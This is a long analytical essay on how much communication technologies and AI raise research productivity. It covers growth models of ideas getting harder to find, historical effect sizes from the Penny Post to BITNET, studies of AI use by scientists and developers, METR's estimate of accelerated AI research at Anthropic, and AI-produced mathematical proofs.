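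The corrections barely change total factor productivity. If computers are better than the official figures suggest, the economy produced more, but firms also used more capital to produce it, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated the value of free online services from the time people spend on them, and found yearly gains equivalent to about 0.3 points of growth. Labour productivity growth slowed by about 1.75 points, so counting all of these gains would explain only about a sixth of the slowdown. Byrne and colleagues would not count them at all, because an evening on YouTube combines a cheap service with the user's own leisure, much like playing football with one's children. The NBER's *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* (2016) summarises a separate study that also rejects mismeasurement as the explanation.

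Their reply seems convincing about business output. It has less force for scientific discoveries that no firm has used yet.

### Gains too small to see, or gained at a neighbour's expense

Some gains that were large locally had little effect on national figures. BITNET added perhaps 180 university patents a year, or around 0.4% of the roughly 47,000 patents American inventors received in 1990. Triplett describes the same problem with computers, which made up about 2% or less of the country's capital stock in the early 1990s. Even very fast growth in computing power could therefore add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to economic growth.

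Part of the gain may also have come from other places, as in the earlier example where one town gained ten patents and its neighbour lost ten. The engineering journals that Agrawal and Goldfarb studied are close to that case, but patent libraries showed no clear sign of drawing inventing away from elsewhere.

So movement between places probably explains some of the missing growth but not most of it. Comparing countries instead of towns would not settle the question, because ideas also cross borders, so a country that gained from better communication would also raise its neighbours' growth.

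### Ideas becoming harder to find

The best-supported explanation is that research keeps getting harder, so better communication mostly offsets the added difficulty. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort and research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Effort rose substantially almost everywhere, and research productivity fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

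Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3% a year. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Two of the figures for BITNET's effect on university patents are gains of 11% and 34%. A 5.3% annual fall would cancel the first in about two years and the second in about five and a half. If these numbers are right, flat national growth is not evidence that email and the web failed to help, since growth might have fallen without them.

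Critics can object to how Bloom and colleagues define research productivity. They divide a percentage growth rate by the number of researchers, so productivity counts as constant only if the same number of people can keep producing the same percentage improvement. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. The last doubling added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first and took only 18 times as many researchers. It seems odd to call that a collapse in productivity.

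Triplett suggested that people who marvel at the number of new products are counting on an arithmetic scale when they should use a logarithmic one. An economy with twice as many products needs twice as many new ones to grow at the same rate. The number of new products as a percentage of existing ones is therefore the right measure for explaining why national growth didn't rise.

A more serious difficulty is that total factor productivity measures more than ideas. Its growth can slow because firms adopt existing ideas late or face less competition. Fernald and colleagues cite work by Philippe Aghion and co-authors and by Maarten De Ridder in which information technology eventually weakened firms' incentives to innovate. In that case, ideas might be no harder to find, but firms would have less reason to look for them. Research effort is also hard to measure. Many inventors in the 1930s worked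 outside formal laboratories, so recorded effort has probably grown faster than true effort. Both problems would exaggerate the fall in research productivity, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, and they don't apply to chips.

Other readers accept the finding but dispute what follows from it. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay, argues that people outside academic economics have misread the paper. Growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy compares the paper with other evidence on research and development and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

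### How much a lasting improvement adds

A simple formula that economists use for this shows what a better way of communicating would do to growth:

growth of knowledge = a × S ÷ A^β

Here S is effective research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by how much each gets done. A is the stock of knowledge, usually measured by total factor productivity, and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about β%. If A grows by 1.7% a year and research productivity falls by 5.3% a year, β is about 3. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.1 for the American economy.

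If growth has been steady at 1% a year and β is 3, A^3 has grown by 3% a year, so effective effort must also have grown by 3% a year. Now suppose a new technology permanently makes every researcher m times as effective, and the number of researchers keeps growing as before.

Growth at first becomes m times as fast, because S has jumped and A hasn't changed. But A soon rises above its old path, which makes each further idea harder to find than it would have been by that date. Growth returns to 1% once A^β is also m times its old path, at which point A itself is only m^(1/β) times its old path. So even a permanent technology raises the level of A without permanently raising its growth rate.

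The formula also gives the speed. With an underlying growth rate of g, after t years:

(A ÷ its old path)^β = m − (m − 1) × e^(−βgt)

For a small improvement, half of the eventual gain arrives after ln 2 ÷ (βg) = 0.693 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 23 years. The table shows results for three sizes of improvement.

| Lasting rise in effective effort | Growth at first | Growth after 10 years | Gain in knowledge after 10 years | Long-run gain |
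|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.11% | 1.08% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 34% | 1.34% | 1.23% | 2.9% | 10% |
| Tenfold | 10% | 3.0% | 49% | 115% (about 2.2 times the old path) |

The first row shows why an improvement the size of BITNET's would be invisible in national data. It would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over its first decade, while the official US growth figure fell by 0.7 points between 2024 and 2025. Even this estimate is generous, because it applies the gain in university patents to all research in the country. If the network instead raised all patents by 0.4%, the long-run gain would be about 0.13%.

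A tenfold rise would be obvious, but its effect on growth would fade quickly. Growth would drop from 10% to 3% within a decade, and half of the total gain would arrive in about 13 years, because knowledge would quickly exceed its old path and the remaining ideas would become harder to find sooner.

The smaller β is, the larger the eventual gain and the longer it takes to arrive. If β were 1, an 11% rise in effort would eventually raise the stock of knowledge by 11%, but half of that gain would take 69 years to arrive. A tenfold rise would eventually multiply the stock by ten. If β were 0.5, the 11% rise in effort would eventually raise the stock by 23%, and half of that gain would take 139 years. If β were zero, ideas would never get harder to find and growth would stay m times as fast forever, which is a true growth effect.

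The first decade would look almost the same in every case. After ten years, an 11% rise in research effort raises productivity by 0.9% if β is 3 and by 1.1% if β is zero. No national productivity series is accurate enough to distinguish the two, so economists have to base their beliefs about the long run on the history of research effort, as Bloom and colleagues do, rather than on what happened after a particular technology arrived.

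β also varies widely between fields. Chip density doubled 21 times while the research effort behind it doubled just over four times, so β is about 0.2 for chips. An 11% rise in effective effort in chip research would eventually make chips about 69% denser than they would otherwise be. Half of that gain would arrive in roughly ten years, because density grows by about 35% a year rather than 1%.

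## What AI has been claimed and measured to do for research

An 11% rise in researchers' output would be barely visible in national statistics. People who expect AI to transform research usually have in mind something closer to the tenfold rise, but they can mean two different things by it.

In AI-mediated collaboration, AI systems help researchers find, inform and coordinate with one another, for example by searching the literature or suggesting a partner. In AI as researcher, AI systems do the research tasks themselves. Both raise S, the effective research effort in the growth formula. AI-mediated collaboration can do so only by making each human researcher more effective, whereas AI researchers add to the number of researchers, and a company can run as many as it can pay for. The penny post, patent libraries and BITNET all carried information between people, so they are much closer precedents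 for AI-mediated collaboration than for AI as researcher.

### The claims

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in October 2024 that powerful AI would fit the next 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years. He stressed that the AI would act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data.

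Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. He bases it on the argument that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, may drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a way of editing genes.

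CRISPR partly illustrates the value of connecting knowledge, since the basic fact was already in print, but the example was chosen with hindsight. A biologist in 1990 could read thousands of curious facts about bacteria and had no way to tell which one would matter. Amodei does allow for the time experiments take, and doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

The Harvard Growth Lab press release *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026) suggests that AI collaboration tools could do for invention today what industrial research laboratories did in the 1920s, by making it easier to coordinate specialists. The suggestion draws on *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024), a historical study of 1.6 million American patents.

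Hartog and colleagues found that a team in a company with a research laboratory was 3.3 percentage points more likely to patent a new combination of technologies than a lone inventor who had no company and wasn't an engineer. This is a large difference, since only 5.4% of patents contained a new combination. Teams without a company did no better than the lone inventors. Laboratory teams also worked together repeatedly and were less limited by distance than other teams.

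These are associations, and about a third of the advantage of teams disappears after accounting for changes in each technological field. The advantage of company teams also shrank after 1945, and in the last quarter of the century they produced fewer new combinations than independent teams. Even if the laboratories did cause the surge in the 1920s, they did much more than make coordination easier. They also gave their staff salaries, equipment and years to work on a problem, none of which an AI system provides by introducing two chemists to each other.

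In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought this was most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics and signs that AI is already speeding up AI research.

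Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that there is about a 20% chance of a runaway acceleration that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about how long AI systems can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

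### A day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment on AI and teamwork at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on real product problems from their own business units, and independent evaluators scored their proposals.

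The table compares the groups, with quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI. The ranges are rough calculations from the published standard errors.

| Group | Quality of proposal | Rough 95% range | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 7.7% |
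| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. A human partner added 0.24 to the quality of a proposal when neither had AI, but only 0.02 when both did. So on average the AI took the place of a colleague. That is closer to AI as researcher than to AI-mediated collaboration, because the AI did not connect people with each other.

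The AI spread knowledge across professional boundaries. Without it, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People who didn't normally develop products also benefited a lot from AI. They scored 0.32 higher working alone with it, but hardly any higher working in pairs without it.

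Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal (15.0%, compared with 9.5% of pairs without AI and 7.7% of individuals with AI). This suggests that a human partner might still matter for the best work, but the difference from pairs without AI was not statistically significant, and the difference from individuals with AI was only marginally significant.

AI helped less with choosing among ideas. Everyone wrote down five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI. The AI groups' chosen ideas were still better on average because they had better ideas to choose from. This is the reverse of what Brucks and Levav found for video calls, which reduced the number of creative ideas but did not affect people's choice among them.

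The experiment measured one day of early product development, not research. The evaluators judged written proposals, and those from people with AI were more than twice as long. Some of the higher scores may reflect length and polish rather than better thinking, and no one yet knows how many of the proposals became products.

### More papers, narrower topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by about 5% with AI use, and they engaged with one another's work 22% less.

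The threefold gap can't all be an effect of AI. Scientists with large grants, many students and good computers were probably more likely to take up AI, and would have published more than others even without it. The study also covers machine learning tools from long before chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the latest systems. The narrowing is easier to believe, because AI works best where data are already plentiful, and scientists have good reason to move to those areas.

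This complicates the idea that AI will bring researchers together. If each scientist benefits while research concentrates on fewer topics, the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of really new ideas.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. After researchers began to use language models, they posted about a third more papers in one large archive of physics and computer science, and over 50% more in archives for biology and for social science.

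Good writing also became a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers that people wrote themselves, but a worse chance among those written with AI help. As a measure of the innovation rate, paper counts after 2022 therefore have a problem similar to the earlier one with cheap post and patent applications, because a technology that makes papers easier to write raises the count even if nobody discovers more.

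The same study found that researchers who used language models cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. This is encouraging for access to knowledge and resembles the effect of patent libraries, which mostly helped inventors find what others had already written. Citing a wider range of work is not evidence that the researchers made better use of it.

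In May 2025 MIT disowned a study by one of its doctoral students, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The study described a purported randomised trial in a working research laboratory, which the other studies lack, at a company with over 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams* describes the reported results, in which teams with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. People still quote the 44%, but it is not evidence that AI helps or hinders research.

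### Code is not the same as software

Economists and AI evaluators have much better data on software developers than on scientists, because programming tools record nearly everything developers do. Software development is also directly part of research, since much of the work of improving AI models is programming.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. That result is now out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to join the follow-up because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had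 also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, compared two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between model generations, but it comes from a single, well-defined task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

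*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Both coding assistants and the more independent AI agents raised developers' coding productivity by more than they raised the companies' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check changes before they go into use. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

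DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), an article on an MIT study of 100,000 developers, reports a much larger gap. The amount of code rose 17-fold, while software rose by only about 30%. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products, which a count of software would miss. But lines of code, like the number of papers, are a poor measure of what AI adds.

### AI research at Anthropic

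If AI already speeds up research anywhere, it is most likely doing so at AI companies. Patel cites figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who use AI coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

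METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the second. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and are confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the increase.

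Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is 1.4 times the old rate, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

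This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how AI affects the speed of research across a whole organisation, but it is much weaker than the evidence on BITNET. There is no comparison group of similar companies that didn't use AI. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, which AI is best at. Anthropic, which could remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

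A faster pace doesn't mean that AI can do the research unaided. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

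In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and doesn't see the gains. Patel agrees that the models are less productive in ordinary jobs because they can't learn on the job as people do. The forecast of recursive self-improvement depends on AI research being different, because a company can measure whether a new training method works and let AI systems try thousands of methods.

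### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do research. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, reports that checking the proof by computer took less than 48 hours.

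On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in some larger number systems called quadratic fields. Each quadratic field has a "class group" that measures how badly the rule fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often these groups contain certain patterns. One prediction is that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1.

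Mathematicians had proved the matching result for three in 1971, but for five they hadn't even shown that the average was finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that two systems of cooperating AI agents, running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, produced the 191-page proof and a 70-page companion paper. The agents also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, a visiting researcher at DeepMind, who guided the work. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers credit the agents with generating the arguments.

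These results support the claim about AI as a researcher. In each case the AI did a large share of the reasoning, and nobody needed a network of human colleagues. Credit is still hard to divide. For the Riemann proof, the Clay Institute hasn't decided who should get the prize, because its rules predate AI. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points out that OpenAI's 88 hours followed a great deal of human research, and that the announcement started a dispute over what counts as an AI discovery.

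It is also easier to credit AI with these results than to credit printing with a city's growth. Nobody had proved the next case of Cohen and Lenstra's prediction in over 40 years, so it is very unlikely that someone would have proved it that week without AI. But the results don't give a rate of progress. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail on, and no one has measured how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving.

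Patel thinks the models succeed largely through "search-and-match discovery", in which they draw on many fields at once and match a method from one to a problem in another. Libraries and mailing lists helped people do the same thing. A model trained on the literature of both fields doesn't have to find the right colleague or persuade them to reply, so AI used as a researcher could provide much of the benefit that people expect from better collaboration, without people collaborating more.

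Proofs are only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI models can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of enquiry. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in an interview that AI makes papers richer and broader but not deeper. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and argues that they matter less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and not whether it adds to understanding. That seems right about AI companies, but it is less reassuring about physics or medicine, where choosing the question is a large part of the work and a computer can't check answers the way it can check proofs.

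### What shows up in the economy

None of this is clearly visible in national productivity yet. American total factor productivity has grown only slightly faster since 2023 than it did in 2005–2022. GDP is a worse guide because building a data centre adds to it, whether or not the computers inside ever help anyone discover something.

The mathematical results are only weeks or months old, and proofs about class groups have no obvious commercial use. AI may also have helped engineers and chemists in ways that will take years to reach their products. The productivity figures for 2026 are therefore a fair test of AI's effect on the economy so far, but a poor one of its effect on research.

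## What past effect sizes imply for AI

It is too early to measure how much AI will speed up research as a whole, but the gains from earlier technologies give some idea of what to expect. The table lists the main estimates of those gains.

| Technology | Setting | Outcome | Size | Time span | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | European cities, 1500–1600 | City population | +21% to +79% | A century | Indirect; the low figure is more reliable |
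| Penny Post | Towns of British scientists, 1830s–1840s | Citations between towns | About 70% of the drop associated with high postage disappeared | A decade | Moderate |
| Penny Post | English and Welsh towns, 1830s–1840s | Patents | +12% for a town that gained one standard deviation more access | A decade | Weak; range includes zero |
| Atlantic telegraph cable | Cotton trade, 1865–1867 | Value of trade | Gain worth 8% of American cotton exports | A year | Strong on trade, silent on invention |
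| Railways | Swedish municipalities, 1840–1910 | Chance of a joint patent | Roughly doubled | A decade | Moderate |
| Carnegie libraries | American towns, from 1883 | Patents | +7% to +11% | 20 years | Moderate |
| Patent libraries | Areas within 15 miles, 1975–1997 | Patents per head | +18% | Five years | Moderate |
| BITNET | American universities, 1980s | University patents | +11% to +52% | About five years | Strong that there was a gain, weak on its size |
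| BITNET | Pairs of American universities, 1981–1991 | Joint engineering papers | +40% | Several years | Strong |
| Business internet | American counties, 1990–2005 | Patents | +2% for one standard deviation more use | A decade | Weak; range includes zero |
| Broadband | Multinationals' research units, 1997–2011 | Patents | +25% in units that another subsidiary managed | Several years | Moderate |
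| Broadband | Rich countries, 1996–2007 | Income per head | +2.7% to +3.9% | Up to a decade | Weak |

These numbers can't sensibly be averaged because they measure different outcomes, including city size, the value of the cotton trade and patents. Even the patent estimates measure different changes. The Penny Post and business internet figures compare places that gained more with places that gained less, while the BITNET and patent library figures compare places that had the technology with places that didn't.

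The percentages also apply to very different baselines. The 18% gain from patent libraries is about 23 patents a year in an average region, because it covers everyone who invents there. The BITNET gain is about half a patent a year per university, even if it was 52%.

Still, nothing in the table is close to a tenfold rise. Only joint patents doubled, and inventors might otherwise have taken out some of those alone. If AI had effects the size of BITNET's, the researchers who adopted it would gain some tens of per cent, and national productivity would hardly change.

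### The limit on faster communication

A tool that speeds up only communication leaves the rest of the work as slow as before. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 20 of them go on finding papers, reading, writing and talking to colleagues. If a tool cut those 20 hours to nothing, the project would still take 80 hours, so researchers could finish 1.25 times as many projects. In general, if communication takes a share f of research time and becomes s times faster, research speeds up by

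1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it for programs in which only some of the steps can run in parallel.

| Share of time spent communicating | Communication twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A tenfold gain requires f, the share of research time spent on communication, to be at least 90%. At 90%, communication would have to take no time, and at 95% it would have to become 19 times faster.

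Surveys of how researchers spend their time give a rough idea of f. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at large American research universities. They expected to work 49 hours a week and to spend 37% of that time on research, 27% on teaching, 16% on administration and 9% on raising money. In *The political economy of academic publishing*, professors in Austria reported spending a similar share, 35%, on research.

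The American survey doesn't split research hours into communication and other work, so 20% for scientists is only a guess. By the survey's figures, if AI eliminated the time professors spend writing grant applications and they used it for research, their research time would rise from 37% to 46% of the week, a gain of about 24%.

The data on engineers are better. For *Design engineers and technical professionals at work*, Allard, Levine and Tenopir (2008) had observers follow 103 engineers through the working day at six high-tech firms in the United States and India. The engineers spent 25.6% of their time on what the researchers call information events, but 73–92% of that time went on software, including design and simulation programs. Much of that software use was the engineering work itself. Web searches and reading took only about 2–7% of the day.

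Talking and writing to people took far more time. *The Changing Communication Patterns of Engineers* (Levine, Allard and Tenopir, 2011), by the same team, reports that most of the engineers spent over half the day on the phone, email and messaging. Adding the two figures gives about 75%, which is too high because the engineers often did two things at once, such as answering email while writing a document.

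Robinson (2010), in *An empirical analysis of engineers' information behaviors*, got a similar figure by a different method. For 20 working days, 78 design engineers carried handheld computers that prompted them once an hour to record what they were doing. Acquiring and providing information took 55.75% of their time. At that value of f, instant communication would make them 2.3 times as productive, and communication ten times as fast would make them twice as productive.

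Even 2.3 is probably too high. When Robinson's engineers got information from other people, they spent relatively less of the time finding it and more of it solving problems and making decisions. A tool that only carries messages can't help much with solving problems or making decisions. Time surveys count a conversation about why a part keeps cracking as communication, even though most of it is thinking.

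People may also communicate more when doing so becomes cheaper or easier. The British posted four times as many letters within ten years of the postal reform. Robinson's engineers spent substantially more time receiving unsolicited information than information they had asked for. If AI makes it easier to write reports and papers, researchers could easily end up with more to read, and the share of time they spend on communication might not fall.

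If the full gain arrived in every field and lasted, a 2.3-fold rise in research effort would eventually leave the stock of knowledge 31% above its old path, and a 1.25-fold rise would leave it 8% above. This assumes the economy-wide estimate of β = 3 for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Different partners and different problems

The calculation holds only if researchers do the same projects faster. A researcher who finds a better partner or hears about a better problem gets more out of every hour, and the share of time spent communicating doesn't limit that gain.

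If BITNET raised university patenting by 11% purely by saving time, it must have saved inventors about a tenth of their research time. To raise patenting by 52% that way, it would have had to save about a third. A 1980s network that carried text messages and files is unlikely to have saved that much time, so if the 52% figure is closer to the truth, most of the gain came from something else.

After joining BITNET, universities produced more joint patents with inventors near other BITNET universities, and more patents containing a word new to American patenting. But the share of joint patents that came from new teams hardly changed, and many of the engineers who wrote papers together across universities had already worked together. Patent libraries helped new teams only slightly more than existing ones (25% against 22%). So better communication changed who worked together, but mostly by making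 it easier for researchers to work with people they already knew or could easily have met.

With f at 20%, a tenfold gain would require each project to be worth eight times as much as before. In multinational firms, patents with an inventor from headquarters get about 60% more citations than their affiliates' other patents. Even if collaboration caused all of that difference, which is unlikely, the total gain would be 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 with f at 20%, or 3.6 with f at 55.75%. BITNET's extra patents, by contrast, received about a third fewer citations than the rest.

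Average effects could mislead if a few discoveries account for most progress, as Amodei argues about biology. One lucky introduction could then matter more than many faster emails. But the evidence on rare successes isn't encouraging either. Teams spread across cities are less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, and cheaper phone calls raised the share of breakthrough patents only from 22% to about 24%. AI may even worsen the choice of problems, since scientists who used it published more but, as a group, covered a narrower range of topics.

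### Why the past may understate AI

Most of the estimates in the table compare places, so they leave out any gains those places share. A discovery at a university with email helps everyone who reads the paper, including people at universities without it. If the worldwide benefit was much larger than the local one, economists could not detect it, because they have no world without BITNET to compare with ours. The boycott after the First World War suggests that international exchange matters a lot, because scientists who lost access to frontier research from abroad produced fewer new ideas.

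The studies also cover short periods. The BITNET data end four years after each university joined, when the gap was still widening. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity. Researchers who have had good AI systems for only a year or two have probably not yet reorganised their work around them.

A stronger reason is that AI can do the research itself. Letters and emails only carry researchers' ideas, so the time-share limit applies to them in full. An AI system that runs experiments and proves theorems also speeds up the other 80% of the work.

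AI companies provide the best evidence of how large this could be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic implies for researchers. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of that assessment. The argument has three steps:

- A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. AI assistance speeds up only the second, so a doubled pace overall means that researchers are finding better algorithms about 2 to 3 times as fast.
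- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the doubled pace might take about ten times the labour.

Cotra calls the estimate of a tenfold speed-up very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. No communication technology has produced a comparable gain. Cotra adds that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

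The conclusion depends heavily on the pace having doubled, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. When METR includes other companies' models, its estimate of the increase is only 1.4-fold. With that figure, the first two steps give roughly a threefold gain in labour instead of a four- to ninefold one.

Even if all of Cotra's numbers are right, a tenfold gain in researchers' labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Progress ten times as fast would require either far more labour than that or research that depends less on inputs other than labour.

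### Why the past may overstate AI

Economists mostly study networks that succeeded, so the table probably shows better-than-average technologies. They may also favor outcomes where a technology helped. For example, they have measured what the telegraph did for cotton merchants, whom it clearly helped, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of its effect on the number of patents. AI has clearly been adopted, so the first problem matters less for it than for a brand-new tool, but researchers may still be more eager to publish the outcomes that improved.

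Patent counts may also reflect filing more than discovery, since post offices and railway towns made it easier to apply. If easier filing accounts for part of the 18% or the 11%, the precedents for AI are smaller than those figures suggest. Patent and paper counts will probably be even less reliable for measuring AI's effect, since language models can help write both applications and papers.

Some steps also stay slow, and even in AI research, ideas are only one input. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Finding algorithms is a job that AI can do, but Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI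 research, since researchers have to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to buy them more computing power. When Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half. In this model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Unlike in the time-share formula, the pace has no ceiling as labour grows, but the returns fall quickly. Ten times the labour with the same computers gives a pace 3.5 times as fast.

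Anthropic has bought more computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers, and spending was already growing fast before research sped up, so they don't show how much of the acceleration came from computing power. Tadepalli's objection seems right in direction, but neither the 80% nor the figure below half is precise. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

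In software development, slow steps can limit the gains from writing code faster. In the MIT study of 100,000 developers, the amount of code rose 17-fold and the amount of software by about 30%. The time-share formula gives the same result if writing code takes a quarter of the work of making software, because 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 17) = 1.31. The fit may be a coincidence, but a quarter is a plausible share because developers also decide what to build, test it and get colleagues to review it.

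### Mathematics and medicine

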